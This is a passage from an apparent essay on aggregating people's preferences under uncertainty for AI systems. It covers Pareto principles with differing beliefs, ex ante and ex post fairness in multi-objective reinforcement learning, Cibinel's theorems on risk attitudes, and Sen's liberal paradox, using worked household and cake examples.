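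Critch and Russell recognise that a deal works only if people still honour it after losing the bet. That is a lot to ask of nations. A country whose forecasts had failed for ten years would have almost no influence over a powerful system it helped to build, and would have a strong reason to leave.

Pitis objects that the result is worse for the parties as a group when the agent has better information than they do, and thinks that effort should go into bringing people's probabilities together. If the robot has looked in the box and seen a red cake, it shouldn't let Bob accept the bet. Critch and Russell could reply that their theorem covers only disagreements that the robot can't resolve, so the robot should first tell Bob what it saw. But if Bob refuses to believe it, the theorem still applies and the robot still has to offer the bet. Pitis would instead calculate everyone's returns with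 the agent's probabilities, which overrides Bob's judgement about the facts but not his wishes.

The rule also gives more weight to the interests of people whose factual beliefs turn out to be right, which is the wrong reason to favour them. Desai and colleagues show that the robot behaves as if it were unsure which of two worlds it is in, one where Alice is right about the facts and only her utility counts, and another where the same is true of Bob. Critch admits that many people would say this confuses what is with what ought to be. Alice's hunger doesn't matter more because she correctly predicted that the cake would be red. Similarly, a system that sets the heating shouldn't give less weight to Chen's asthma because Chen is bad at forecasting the weather.

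Critch also lists several practical problems, and a variation on the cake example shows two of them. Suppose Alice is only 60 per cent sure of red, while Bob is still 90 per cent sure of green. With equal starting weights, the robot still gives the whole cake to whoever guessed right. Alice now expects 18, less than the 20 she would get from sharing, so she has no reason to accept the policy even though it is Pareto optimal.

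She also has a reason to lie. If she claims to be only 50 per cent sure that the cake is red, a green cake reduces her weight in the robot's decisions by less, and the robot then cuts the cake in half instead of giving it all to Bob. She still gets all of a red cake. By her true beliefs, lying has an expected value of 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 20 = 26.

### When people agree on the probabilities too

An obvious fix is to respect a unanimous preference only when people agree about both the facts and what they want. Mongin rejected this fix because of the following example.

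An urn contains black and white balls, and about one in every hundred is white. Two people each draw a ball, look at it without showing anyone, and put it back. An observer then asks each of them separately how likely it is that they drew an even number of white balls between them (zero or two).

Someone who drew a black ball will say 99 per cent, because the other ball was probably black too. Someone who drew a white ball will say 1 per cent, because theirs was probably the only white one. If both people say 1 per cent, the observer can infer that each drew a white ball. That makes two white balls, so the event that both people consider very unlikely has certainly happened.

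Suppose the observer must choose between two options: serving cake to both people only if the number is even, or only if it is odd. Both want cake and believe the number is odd, so they prefer the second option for the same reasons. If the observer respects their preference, neither gets any cake, because the number is even.

The problem arises because each person has private information and doesn't know the other's answer. Once they hear each other's answers, both can work out that there were two white balls, and their preferences change. Mongin conjectured that in more complicated cases people might need to exchange answers many times before their agreement was safe to follow.

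An AI system that questions people separately is in the observer's position, and so is a developer who collects judgments from annotators who never meet. Agreement among the people questioned is evidence about what they know, and the right conclusion from it can be the opposite of what they all say. To reach that conclusion, the system has to ask how each person came to their view.

### Restricting the Pareto principle

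Economists have proposed several weaker versions of the Pareto principle that exclude bets like the one over the cake. These versions differ in which unanimous preferences the group must respect.

| Version of the principle | The group must respect a unanimous preference if | Does it rank the bet above sharing? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | everyone has it | yes |
| Restricted | everyone also agrees on the probabilities of the relevant events | no |
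| No-betting | some single belief would also make the change better for everyone it affects | no |
| Belief-proof | it holds under the beliefs that society can consider reasonable | no |
| Robust | each person's preference holds under every probability that this person finds plausible | yes, if Alice's and Bob's beliefs are exact |
| Robust, common tastes | the robust condition holds and everyone values the possible outcomes alike | no |

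A "no" means that the principle doesn't rank the bet above sharing. Alice and Bob don't prefer sharing, so the principle doesn't rank it above the bet either, and the designers need another way to decide between the two.

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler proposed the restricted version in 2004. They proved that a group that follows it and maximises expected utility must use a weighted sum of people's utilities and a weighted average of their probabilities. With equal weights, the robot puts the probability of red at 50 per cent and shares the cake.

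Pivato and Tchouante (2024), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, raise two objections. The first is that people may agree on a probability only because each lacks information that another has, as with the urn. A planner who knows people's beliefs well enough to apply the principle could often pool that information instead.

The second objection is that the group's opinion depends on whether it averages its members' probabilities before or after learning something new. Suppose the baker mentions strawberries, and both Alice and Bob think this is nine times as likely if the cake is red. Alice's probability of red rises from 90 to about 99 per cent and Bob's from 10 to 50, so their average is now 74 per cent. But if the group starts from its average of 50 per cent and then updates on the remark, it reaches 90. A geometric average, which Dietrich proposed in 2021,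 gives 90 per cent either way, but it doesn't recover the private information that averaging hides.

### Ruling out bets

No-betting Pareto, which Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler proposed in 2013, allows people to disagree about probabilities as long as the deal doesn't depend on the disagreement. In one of their examples, Agnes has an idea for a company that would make $10 million if it succeeded and lose the initial $1 million if it failed. She thinks it has a 90 per cent chance of success but doesn't want to risk her own money. Barry, an investor, thinks the chance is 30 per cent and offers the $1 million in return for half the profit. He expects to gain 0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.8 million dollars. Both would expect to gain under any shared probability of success above one in six, so the deal satisfies no-betting Pareto.

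Gilboa and colleagues proved that a pure bet never passes the test. They define a bet as a deal in which people whose starting amounts are certain only move existing resources among themselves. Each person wants more of the same good and doesn't enjoy risk for its own sake. For everyone to gain under a shared belief, each person would therefore have to expect a larger amount. Their expected amounts can't all rise, because a bet creates no new resources.

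They also found an equivalent test that doesn't mention probabilities. Some shared belief makes a change better for everyone exactly when, whatever weights we give to people, the weighted total rises in at least one possible state of the world. The cake bet fails this test because, with equal weights, the total falls from 40 to 30 whether the cake is red or green, so no shared belief could justify the bet.

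Once designers of AI systems know that everyone prefers the change, they can check whether a shared belief could justify it from the utilities alone, without finding out what anyone believes. Gilboa and colleagues imagine a financial regulator who asks the parties to a large deal to name one belief under which they would all gain.

However, the shared belief can be far-fetched. In another example, Abigail and Bart each have 2 units of income and can invest them jointly. The investment pays 3 to Abigail and nothing to Bart in the first state of the world, nothing to Abigail and 3 to Bart in the second, and 4 to each of them in the third. Abigail is certain of the first state and Bart is certain of the second, so both want to invest. If all three states were equally likely, each would expect 7/3, which is more than 2, so the investment passes even though both consider the third state impossible.

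Gilboa and colleagues defend this result by arguing that if at least one person is wrong, everyone may be wrong. They accept that the designers must then choose the states carefully, because they could get any bet through the test by imagining a state in which it makes everyone very happy.

The economists Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong avoid this by considering only beliefs that lie between those of the people involved. They call an option inefficient if, for every such belief, some alternative would be better for someone and worse for no one. The alternative can be different for each belief.

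The cake bet is inefficient in this sense if the robot can randomise. If the probability of red is 90 per cent, as Alice thinks, the bet has an expected value of 27 for her and 3 for Bob. The robot could instead ignore the colour, give Alice the whole cake with a probability of 80 per cent and otherwise share it between them. This would be better for both, with expected values of 28 for Alice and 4 for Bob. A similar alternative exists for every probability between 10 and 90 per cent. This is an argument against the bet, whereas no-betting Pareto only removes an argument for it.

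Alice and Bob may still want to bet, and the cake is theirs. If they understand and agree to the terms, their consent is a reason to let them go ahead, even if one of them is bound to regret it. Gilboa and colleagues think the case for restrictions is strongest for institutions that manage other people's money, such as pension funds. An AI system that arranges a bet based on its estimates of two people's beliefs and rewards is much more like a pension fund than like two friends who agree to bet with each other.

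### When beliefs are imprecise

Few people have exact probabilities for complicated events, and vaguer beliefs might leave more room for agreement. *Robust Social Decisions* (Danan, Gajdos and colleagues, 2016) represents each person's belief as a range of probabilities. A person clearly prefers one policy to another if the first has a higher expected utility under every probability in that person's range. Robust Pareto requires the group to follow any clear preference that everyone shares.

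In one example, the French government thinks that a European climate policy leaves a 10 to 50 per cent chance of 4°C of warming, and the British government puts the chance at 40 to 60 per cent. Under robust Pareto, the European Commission may use only probabilities that both governments find plausible, which means 40 to 50 per cent. If the ranges don't overlap, the Commission has to give one government no weight. Exact beliefs that differ, such as Alice's and Bob's, never overlap, so the earlier impossibility result still applies to them.

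Overlap also rules out spurious agreement like that in the cake example. If everyone clearly prefers a policy and their ranges share some probability, the policy is better for everyone under that probability, so it also passes the no-betting test.

To cover the other cases, Danan and colleagues suggest applying the principle only when everyone values the possible outcomes the same way. The Commission may then use any probability between 10 and 60 per cent. It could do so even if the French range were only 10 to 30 per cent and the two ranges didn't overlap. This weaker principle doesn't apply to the cake, because Alice and Bob want opposite things.

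Two results from 2025 show how much depends on the details. In Nakamura (2025), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, people don't just sort probabilities into plausible and implausible, but give each probability p a penalty c(p). The penalty is 0 for the most plausible probabilities and grows as they become less plausible. A person ranks policy A at least as high as policy B if, for every p,

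E_p[U(A)] + c(p) ≥ E_p[U(B)]

A can therefore do slightly worse than B under a probability that the person finds hard to believe.

Nakamura proved that a planner who follows the Pareto principle can give everyone a positive weight only if everyone shares a most plausible probability distribution. Suppose Alice considers a 50 per cent chance of red most plausible, Bob considers 51 per cent most plausible, and both regard nearby figures as almost as good. The planner still has to ignore either Alice or Bob, even though overlap was enough when people had simple ranges of probabilities.

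Giving the group the same kind of flexible preferences doesn't help. These preferences may violate transitivity: the group could rank A at least as high as B and B at least as high as C, but not A at least as high as C. Nakamura acknowledges that allowing such violations is more controversial for a planner than for an individual, but the result also covers planners with transitive preferences. A rule that excludes Bob over one percentage point gives us good reason to doubt the Pareto principle in such cases.

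Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, found a problem even when everyone has the same range of probabilities. They consider the requirement that if nobody judges X to be at least as good as Y, the group must not do so either. In their example, two politicians, Ann and Bob, compare a reform with the status quo, which is worth 0 to both. In one state, the reform gives Ann 30 and Bob −70, and in the other it gives Ann −70 and Bob 30. Both think the first state has a probability between 20 and 80 per cent.

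Ann can't rank the status quo at least as high as the reform, because at a probability of 80 per cent the reform is worth 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 70 = 10 to her. Neither can Bob, because at 20 per cent it is worth 10 to him. The group therefore mustn't rank the status quo at least as high either. But the reform produces a total of −40 in both states, so a group that weighs Ann and Bob equally has to rank the status quo higher. Ann and Bob hold the same range of probabilities, but each relies on a different part of it.

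Kurata and Nakamura proved that a group that follows this requirement can give weight to more than one person's tastes only if those people share a single exact probability. They too recommend limiting the requirement to cases where everyone values the outcomes alike.

### Separating values from facts

Settling people's values and the facts separately can avoid many of these problems. *Utilitarian Aggregation with Heterogeneous Beliefs* does this with the belief-proof Pareto principle, which is equivalent to taking one weighted average of people's utilities and another of their probabilities.

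Pivato and Tchouante separate the two questions more completely. How much each person's welfare should count is an ethical question, and how likely the cake is to be red is a factual one, so they see no reason to settle both with one theorem. Their main version of the Pareto principle applies only to choices that depend on events to which everyone gives almost the same probability, such as the spin of a roulette wheel. This restricted principle is enough to show that the group should use a weighted sum of utilities, and it places no limits on the group's beliefs.

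A second condition concerns beliefs. If a choice has only two possible outcomes and everyone agrees which one is better, the group must follow a unanimous preference. When people have exact probabilities, this condition requires the group's probability to be a weighted average of theirs. But the urn is a counterexample to this condition, because both people want cake and both prefer the option that leaves them without any. A designer could accept the first condition, reject the second, and let the system work out the probabilities from all the available evidence, including what people's answers reveal about what they have seen.

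A robot designed in this way would never need to choose the bet to get the highest score. It would use one probability of red for both Alice and Bob, whatever that probability was. If their weights were nearly equal, sharing would score highest. Otherwise, giving the whole cake to the person with more weight would score at least as high as the bet.

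## Gambles that everyone prefers and that leave someone badly off

Alice and Bob preferred the bet to the cake only because their beliefs differed. But people who agree on every probability can also all prefer a gamble that is sure to leave one of them badly off. For example, the single toss of a fair coin between π2 and π3 has expected returns of 5 for Ana, 5.5 for Ben and 5.25 for Chen, so all three prefer it to both π1 and π0.

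To keep the coin as the only source of risk, suppose also that people actually get the returns in the original table.

| | Ana | Ben | Chen | Worst-off person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toss lands heads (π2) | 9 | 3 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Toss lands tails (π3) | 1 | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| π1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| π0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

However the coin lands, someone ends up with less than anyone would have had under π1. All three know this in advance, and none of them is making a mistake. Chen loses if it lands heads and Ana loses if it lands tails, but each would gain enough from the other result to make the toss worthwhile.

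### Before or after the coin lands

Mongin and Pivato (2018) distinguish preferences that people hold ex ante, before they know how things will turn out, from those they hold ex post, once they know. The unanimity test is ex ante because it compares expected returns. Designers can use an aggregation rule ex ante, by calculating each person's expected return and then applying the rule, or ex post, by applying the rule to each possible outcome and then averaging the results.

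| Rule | Toss, judged ex ante | Toss, judged ex post | Best of the four policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 15.75 | 15.75 | 17 (π3) |
| Minimum | 5 | 1.75 | 3 (π1) |
| Product | 144.4 | 65.75 | 67.5 (π2) |

Whether we average over the toss before or after combining the individuals' returns doesn't affect the sum, but it reverses the result under the minimum rule. The lowest expected return from the toss is 5, which is better than the minimum under any policy in the table. The expected lowest return is the average of 2.5 and 1, or 1.75, which is worse than even π0's minimum.

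If the minimum rule is applied ex ante, it ranks the toss above either of the policies the toss might select, which violates expected utility theory. If it is applied ex post, it ranks the toss below π1, even though everyone prefers the toss. By Harsanyi's theorem, a rule that avoids both problems must be a weighted sum of individual rewards, which gives no special protection to the person who ends up worst off.

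AI researchers face the same choice in multi-objective reinforcement learning, where a system learns one policy under several reward functions. They use the word "scalarisation" for turning many returns into a single score. If f is the aggregation rule and Gᵢ is the total reward that person i gets in one run, the two options are:

- scalarised expected return: f( E[G₁], …, E[Gₙ] )
- expected scalarised return: E[ f(G₁, …, Gₙ) ]

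According to *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021), researchers in the field most often maximise the scalarised expected return. The two criteria lead to the same policies if f is linear, like a weighted sum, and to significantly different ones otherwise. Designers who follow this practice with a rule meant to protect the worst-off person may therefore protect only that person's expected return.

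The suitable criterion depends partly on how often the system will run the policy. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2025) studies systems that affect several stakeholders, each with their own reward function, under rules for combining rewards that range from the minimum to the sum. It describes the expected scalarised return as preferable when a single run matters most, and the scalarised expected return as more suitable when the system runs the policy many times and the rewards accumulate.

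In the household example, suppose the system tosses the coin every Monday instead of once, and each policy gives its usual returns in the weeks when it is in force. After a year, there is about a 96 per cent chance that Ana's average return is between 3.9 and 6.1, and all three people have almost certainly done better than under π1. The housemates could also alternate between the two policies without a coin, which would give everyone almost exactly the expected returns from the toss. The conflict is therefore most serious when people can't take turns, as with the sale of a house or a course of medical treatment.

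### A taxi that serves two groups

*AETDICE* (Kim, Suh and colleagues, 2026) compared the two criteria in a simulation. A taxi has 50 steps to serve two groups of passengers. It carries one passenger at a time, and the groups' routes are far apart, so time spent on one group is mostly lost to the other. Each delivery earns 60 points for the first group or 30 for the second, and both groups lose points if the taxi tries to pick up or drop off a passenger in the wrong place. The task comes from *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022), in which each reward function stands for a user and the system maximises expected welfare.

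Kim, Suh and colleagues measured welfare by adding the logarithms of the two groups' returns, which ranks results in the same order as the product. They trained one policy for each criterion and another for a compromise between them, and ran each 100 times. The policy trained on the expected scalarised return consistently served both groups. Under the policy trained on the scalarised expected return, the taxi served only one group in each run, in effect chosen at random, so it treated the groups evenly only on average.

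| Policy trained on | Expected scalarised return | Scalarised expected return |
|---|---|---|
| expected scalarised return | 1.197 | 1.130 |
| the compromise | 0.193 | 1.748 |
| scalarised expected return | 0.110 | 1.804 |

The scores are on a logarithmic scale, so small gaps represent larger proportional differences. Each policy did best on the criterion it was trained for and much worse on the other. The compromise policy was much closer to the coin-tossing taxi than to the even-handed one.

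A second task shows how much reward can be lost by seeking fairness within every run. A point moves through a maze with three goals and earns reward for each by staying near it. The policy trained on the expected scalarised return earned a total of 86 points per run, against 214 for the policy trained on the scalarised expected return. The second policy also had a higher expected return for each goal, though the returns varied much more from run to run. If each goal had belonged to a different person, all three would have had reason to prefer that policy in advance, just as the housemates prefer the toss.

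To be fair within each run, a policy also has to remember what each group has already received. Halfway through one taxi run, after three trips for the first group, the even-handed policy switched to the second group, while the coin-tossing policy carried on with the first. Kim, Suh and colleagues explain that the best action depends on this history, so a policy that responds only to the current situation can't generally be optimal. They solved this by adding each group's running total to the description of the situation. Designers who compare only policies without such a record may leave out the ones that are fairest to the people who end up worst off.

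### Deciding with full information

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012) argue in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!* that a decision-maker should sometimes reject a gamble that is in everyone's expected interest. In their example, two ten-year-olds, Adam and Bill, will soon go blind unless a stranger, Teresa, gives them one of two medicines. Full sight has a utility of 1, a considerable impairment 0.8 and a severe impairment 0.65.

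| Medicine | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails | Each child's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Adam 0.8, Bill 0.8 | Adam 0.8, Bill 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Risky | Adam 1, Bill 0.65 | Adam 0.65, Bill 1 | 0.825 |

These utilities come from the preferences between gambles that an ideally rational guardian would have for each child, so they already allow for caution. A guardian looking after only Adam would want the risky medicine, and so would a guardian looking after only Bill. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve also assume that Teresa is right to care about equality. If she knew which child would do badly, she would choose the equal medicine, although its total utility is slightly lower (1.6 instead of 1.65).

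Their argument then runs as follows:

1. Teresa listens to the guardians because they speak for the children's interests.
2. A guardian who knew how the medicine would turn out would do this better than one who did not.
3. Fully informed guardians would disagree. One would want the risky medicine and the other the equal one.
4. Teresa would then side with the child who would otherwise be worse off, whichever child it was, and choose the equal medicine.
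5. She therefore knows already what she would do with full information, and she should do it now.

To support the second step, they imagine that Teresa knows the risky medicine will harm Bill but his guardian does not. She couldn't justify the choice to Bill by pointing out that his guardian had agreed to it. Nor could she if she didn't know but could have found out with no effort or expense.

Both comparisons are convincing, but in the original case nobody can find out beforehand which child will end up badly off. A defender of the gamble can say that Teresa is therefore not knowingly sacrificing any particular child's interests. The philosopher Johann Frick, who wrote a reply to Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve, has defended judging risky policies by the prospects they offer each person at the time of the choice. On that view, Teresa can tell either child afterwards that she took the chance for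 that child's own sake.

That answer is harder to accept when the gamble affects a whole population. In *Assessing risky social situations*, Fleurbaey considers a change in the climate that is sure to be harmful overall, though each person may gain or lose depending on how it unfolds. If nobody's expected utility falls, an egalitarian who looks only at prospects has to call the change harmless, while knowing that they will judge it a catastrophe by the same standard once it has happened.

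Under the principle of full information, the household's decision still depends on how the designers weigh each person's returns. Designers who care most about the worst-off person would choose π1 over π2 if they knew the coin would land heads, and π1 over π3 if they knew it would land tails, so they should reject the toss. Designers who add up returns would choose π2 over π1 in the first case and π3 over π1 in the second, so they should accept it. For designers who use the minimum rule, the principle doesn't rank the toss against π0, because heads is better for the worst-off person than π0 and tails is worse.

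### Fair chances

The economist Peter Diamond gave another reason to judge people's prospects as well as their outcomes. Suppose the designers had to choose between π3 and a policy that produces the same three returns but always gives Ana an 8 and Ben the 1. A coin toss seems fairer than picking Ana or Ben to lose. Bradley and Stefánsson (2023), in *Fairness and risk attitudes*, describe this as a common judgement and note that it undermines Harsanyi's argument for utilitarianism.

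Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve consider two reasons a lottery might be fair. The first is only that it prevents favouritism, so it adds nothing if everyone already knows that Teresa is impartial. The second is that an equal chance is itself a share of something valuable. They do not choose between these, but they show how to count a chance without giving up their principle. Teresa can include the chance in the description of the outcome, so that Bill ends up with "0.65, after an even chance of full sight". This may be less unfair than if Bill had never had a chance, and Teresa can take that into account even with full information.

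This also helps with the worry that a group that likes coin tosses will want to toss again as soon as the coin lands. The loser has already had a fair chance, so a second toss would add nothing.

Giving people fair chances is a better argument for tossing a coin between π2 and π3 than for preferring the toss to π1. A lottery can make an unavoidable inequality fairer, but under π1 everyone gets 3, so there is no inequality. The case for the toss over π1 has to rest on its higher expected returns or on the fact that people want it.

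### Cibinel's argument

So far, the numbers assigned to each person have reflected their attitude to risk. In their objection to Harsanyi, Sen and Weymark assumed instead that we can measure how well off people are without looking at how they gamble. Cibinel (2024), in *Welfare and autonomy under risk*, asks what respect for people's choices requires under that assumption.

Two patients have the same illness. Each has a welfare level of 0 if the illness continues, 5 after a partial recovery and 10 after a full one. Policy 1 gives them a medicine that will fully cure one of them, with an even chance for each, and do nothing for the other. Policy 2 gives them a medicine that partly cures both.

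| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | (10, 0) | (0, 10) |
| Policy 2 | (5, 5) | (5, 5) |

Each patient's expected welfare is 5 under both policies, so their preferences depend on how they feel about risk. Suppose both patients are risk-seeking and value a gamble by the average square of their welfare. Policy 1 is then worth 50 to each of them and policy 2 is worth 25. If both patients are risk-averse and use the average square root instead, policy 1 is worth 1.58 and policy 2 is worth 2.24.

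If we respect the risk-seeking pair's choice, policy 1 is better. A policy can hardly be better than another unless it turns out better in at least one case, so at least one of the outcomes (10, 0) and (0, 10) must be better than (5, 5). These two outcomes differ only in which patient recovers, so they are equally good, and both must be better than (5, 5). For the risk-averse pair, the same reasoning implies that (5, 5) is better than both.

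The two pairs of patients have the same welfare levels, but the ranking of the outcomes is different. Either something besides welfare affects how good an outcome is, or we should sometimes overrule a preference that everyone shares.

Cibinel's first theorem states exactly what is incompatible. Apart from a technical condition that enough policies and outcomes exist, it has these assumptions:

- **Permissible risk attitudes.** Rational people can have different attitudes to risks to their own welfare.
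- **Dominance.** If policy A is better than policy B, A must turn out better in at least one possible case. If A turns out better in every case, it is better.
- **Ex ante Pareto.** If everyone a choice affects prefers A to B, A is better.
- **Impartiality.** If everyone has the same attitude to risk, and two policies offer the same prospects to different people, neither policy is better.
- **Welfarism.** Two outcomes with the same welfare levels are equally good, and changing people's attitudes to risk doesn't change how outcomes rank.

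No ranking satisfies all of them. Cibinel doesn't assume that people or groups maximise expected utility, or that a group can rank every pair of policies. He also applies ex ante Pareto only to rational people who have the same evidence as the decision-maker and whose preferences concern their own welfare. So no one can reject the patients' choice on the grounds that the patients are ignorant, hold conflicting beliefs or are meddling in other people's lives.

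A welfarist can still deny that different attitudes to risk are rational, or deny that welfare has a scale apart from preferences between gambles, as Greaves did in defending Harsanyi. Cibinel replies with an example in which you care only about a person's welfare, and you know that they either dislike risk and have a mild pain or enjoy risk and have a worse one. If attitudes to risk help to determine welfare, there must be cases like this in which you shouldn't mind which is true. Yet it seems obvious that you should hope for the milder pain. Cibinel admits that this doesn't refute the other side, but it makes the link between welfare and attitudes to risk look artificial.

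### What it costs to give up welfarism

One alternative keeps the sum but converts each person's welfare into a number that also reflects that person's attitude to risk. Cibinel calls this the Risk-Priority View. In the patients' case it gives the right answers for both pairs, but it has strange effects when nobody is taking a risk. Suppose the conversion works like this for a risk-neutral person and a risk-averse one:

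| Welfare level | Risk-neutral person | Risk-averse person |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 8 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the system can raise either the risk-neutral person or the risk-averse person from 0 to 10, it should choose the risk-neutral person. If it can raise either of them from 0 to 2, it should choose the risk-averse person. Neither choice involves uncertainty, so it's hard to see why their attitudes to risk should matter.

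Another alternative, the Unanimity Rule, ranks one policy at least as high as another only if nobody prefers the second. It then ranks outcomes by the policies that led to them. Suppose three people all prefer an even chance of 0 or 20 each to a certain 5 each, and the gamble fails. The rule ranks the outcome in which everyone has 0 above the one in which everyone would have had 5, because everyone preferred the policy that led to it. It fully respects people's choices without considering how well off they end up.

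Cibinel's second theorem shows that a similar choice arises for other theories. He keeps the assumptions about risk attitudes, dominance and ex ante Pareto, and adds two more. The first is that when there is no risk, swapping two people's welfare levels makes an outcome neither better nor worse, whatever their attitudes to risk. The second is that two outcomes with the same welfare levels are equally good. No ranking satisfies all five. The Risk-Priority View violates the assumption about swapping, and the Unanimity Rule violates the assumption about equal welfare levels. Violating the assumption about equal welfare levels can be a problem. As Cibinel notes, the economists Kaplow and Shavell proved that, given a widely accepted continuity assumption, a ranking that violates it will sometimes fail to rank an outcome higher when everyone is better off in it.

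The proof uses a case from John Broome and Simon Blessenohl, which we can adapt to the house. Ben likes risk and Chen dislikes it. The system has two heaters for their bedrooms. The old one gives its user a welfare level of 5, and the new one has an even chance of working perfectly (welfare 10) or failing (welfare 0).

| Who gets the new heater? | It works | It fails |
|---|---|---|
| Ben | Ben 10, Chen 5 | Ben 0, Chen 5 |
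| Chen | Ben 5, Chen 10 | Ben 5, Chen 0 |

Both want Ben to have the new heater. But in each column the two arrangements contain the same welfare levels with the names swapped, so an impartial observer who looks only at welfare has no reason to favour either.

The conflict becomes sharper if giving Chen the new heater also saves a little money and raises each person's welfare by 0.1. If Ben values gambles by the square of his welfare and Chen by the square root, both still want Ben to have the heater, even though giving it to Chen is now certain to turn out better. Blessenohl concluded more generally in 2020 that when people's attitudes to risk differ, it seems that we must sometimes choose either an option that everyone likes less or one that is certain to turn out worse.

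The heater example supports unanimity better than the coin toss does. The housemates' toss leaves the worst-off person worse off than under π1, whereas giving Ben the risky heater creates no more inequality than giving it to Chen. Putting the cautious person in the room with the unreliable heater to gain a tenth of a point would be perverse. This suggests that people's attitudes to risk matter, at least in deciding who should bear a risk that somebody has to bear.

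Cibinel leans towards some non-welfarist view but doesn't claim to have found a satisfactory one. In an earlier paper, *Risk Attitudes and Justifiability to Each* (2022), he proposed resolving Blessenohl's dilemma by considering the complaints each person could make about a choice. He now says a theory built on that proposal would face the same difficulty as the Unanimity Rule over outcomes with equal welfare.

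Dietrich (2025) argues that Harsanyi's theorem implicitly assumes a society that is neutral about risks to welfare, which overrules its members' own attitudes to risk. He proposes that society should adopt their average attitude instead. This seems a reasonable way to decide how much risk a group should take. But if the system applies that average attitude to Ben's and Chen's total welfare, it still has no reason to give the new heater to Ben, because the total doesn't depend on who gets it.

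### Whose gamble is it?

Cibinel thinks that respecting people's autonomy includes deferring to their attitudes to risk. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve made Adam and Bill children to set autonomy aside, but they doubt that it would make much difference if the two were adults. The adults' preferences would still rest on incomplete information. Respecting autonomy also plausibly requires deferring to people only about choices they have a right to make, and the medicine belongs to Teresa.

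The point about information would also count against patients' consent to an operation, since they don't know how it will turn out either, yet surgeons still need that consent. The point about rights is better, and it makes the answer depend on who owns whatever is at stake. Ana, Ben and Chen own the household budget, and the system that spends it works for them. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve accept that if each person has asked the same agent to promote their expected interests, the agent may well have good reason to do what they all prefer.

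A public body may be both an agent and a distributor. In 2009, the US Preventive Services Task Force recommended against routine mammograms for women aged 40 to 49 because it judged that, for each woman, the expected harms slightly outweighed the expected benefits. But routine screening would have helped the women with undiagnosed cancer, who would otherwise be among the worst off.

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve agree that doctors shouldn't advise a woman to do something that is bad for her in expectation. But they think officials who are also responsible for a fair distribution of health shouldn't treat a small expected benefit to everyone as enough to justify a policy. They suggest officials could make screening safer, for example by reducing false alarms, with money taken from services that help every woman a little. Each woman's prospects might then be slightly worse than with no screening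 programme, but fewer women would die early.

An AI system that allocates a health service's scanners has the same two responsibilities as the Task Force. The household system is closer to an ordinary agent, so if the housemates wanted the toss, that would be a strong reason to hold it. But three high expected returns are only evidence that they want it. The toss takes a few sentences to explain, so the system should ask them first, and it should tell Ana that tails would leave her with less than she has now.

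## Private choices and preferences about other people's lives

Respect for people's attitudes to risk was a reason to follow the unanimous preference about the heaters, but respect for people's choices can also count against a unanimous preference. Most people think that Ana and Ben should each choose their own reading, even if others disapprove. Sen (1970) proved in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* that even this modest idea can contradict the Pareto principle.

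### One book, two readers

Sen imagined two people, Prude and Lewd, and a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude would like nobody to read it, but would sooner read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would like to read it, but would enjoy Prude's discomfort even more. Their reward functions might score the outcomes like this:

| Who reads the book? | Prude | Lewd |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 3 | 1 |
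| Prude | 2 | 3 |
| Lewd | 1 | 2 |

Suppose a planner follows unanimous preferences and also lets each person decide about their own reading.

- "Nobody" and "Prude" differ only in whether Prude reads the book. He prefers not to, by 3 to 2, so "nobody" ranks above "Prude".
- "Lewd" and "nobody" differ only in whether Lewd reads the book. She prefers to, by 2 to 1, so "Lewd" ranks above "nobody".
- Both prefer "Prude" to "Lewd", by 2 to 1 and 3 to 2, so "Prude" ranks above "Lewd".

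The three verdicts form a cycle, so whichever outcome the planner picks, another ranks above it. If the two make their own choices, Prude leaves the book alone and Lewd reads it, but both would prefer that Prude read it instead of Lewd.

Sen's theorem shows that no rule that works for every possible set of preferences can both follow unanimous strict preferences and let at least two people each settle one choice between two options. Comparing the strength of people's preferences doesn't remove the conflict. The returns sum to 4, 5 and 3, so a planner who adds them up avoids the cycle, but only by making Prude read the book. The science website Mapping Ignorance reports that the philosopher Hun Chung later showed that the conflict can persist even when people describe and understand the same events differently.

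### An assistant that chooses what two people see

Suppose an AI system chooses the evening reading for Ana and Ben. Each likes novels and thinks the other ought to read political essays. Each gets a reward of 1 for reading novels and a reward of 2 if the other reads essays.

The same numbers could describe a different problem, in which the system controls the music. Each person then scores 1 for playing music through the speakers and 2 if the other wears headphones.

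| Reading | Music | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| novels for both | speakers for both | 1 | 1 |
| essays for both | headphones for both | 2 | 2 |
| essays for Ana only | headphones for Ana only | 0 | 3 |
| essays for Ben only | headphones for Ben only | 3 | 0 |

Both people prefer the second row to the first. In the music case, moving to the second row sensibly solves a real nuisance. In the reading case, the system gives two people essays that neither wants to read, because each wants the other to read them. Ana would choose novels for herself whatever Ben gets, and Ben would choose novels for himself whatever Ana gets, so the cycle from Sen's example recurs. But the returns are identical in the two cases, so a system that uses only returns will treat them alike.

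To detect the problem, the system would need information about which parts of a policy are one person's own business, what that person would choose there, and why the other person's score depends on that choice. For example, Ana cares about Ben's headphones because of what she hears, and about his essays because of what she thinks he should read. The problem is harder to detect from expected returns, since a new policy may change hundreds of things at once and each person's return combines them all into one number.

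### Letting people trade their rights

The philosopher Allan Gibbard replied to Sen in 1974 that people can waive their rights. Prude and Lewd could sign a contract under which Prude reads the book and Lewd doesn't. Both would get what they prefer without anyone overriding them. *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang, 2000) defends this solution, arguing that a liberal who stopped two adults from signing such a contract would be interfering with their choices in the name of protecting them.

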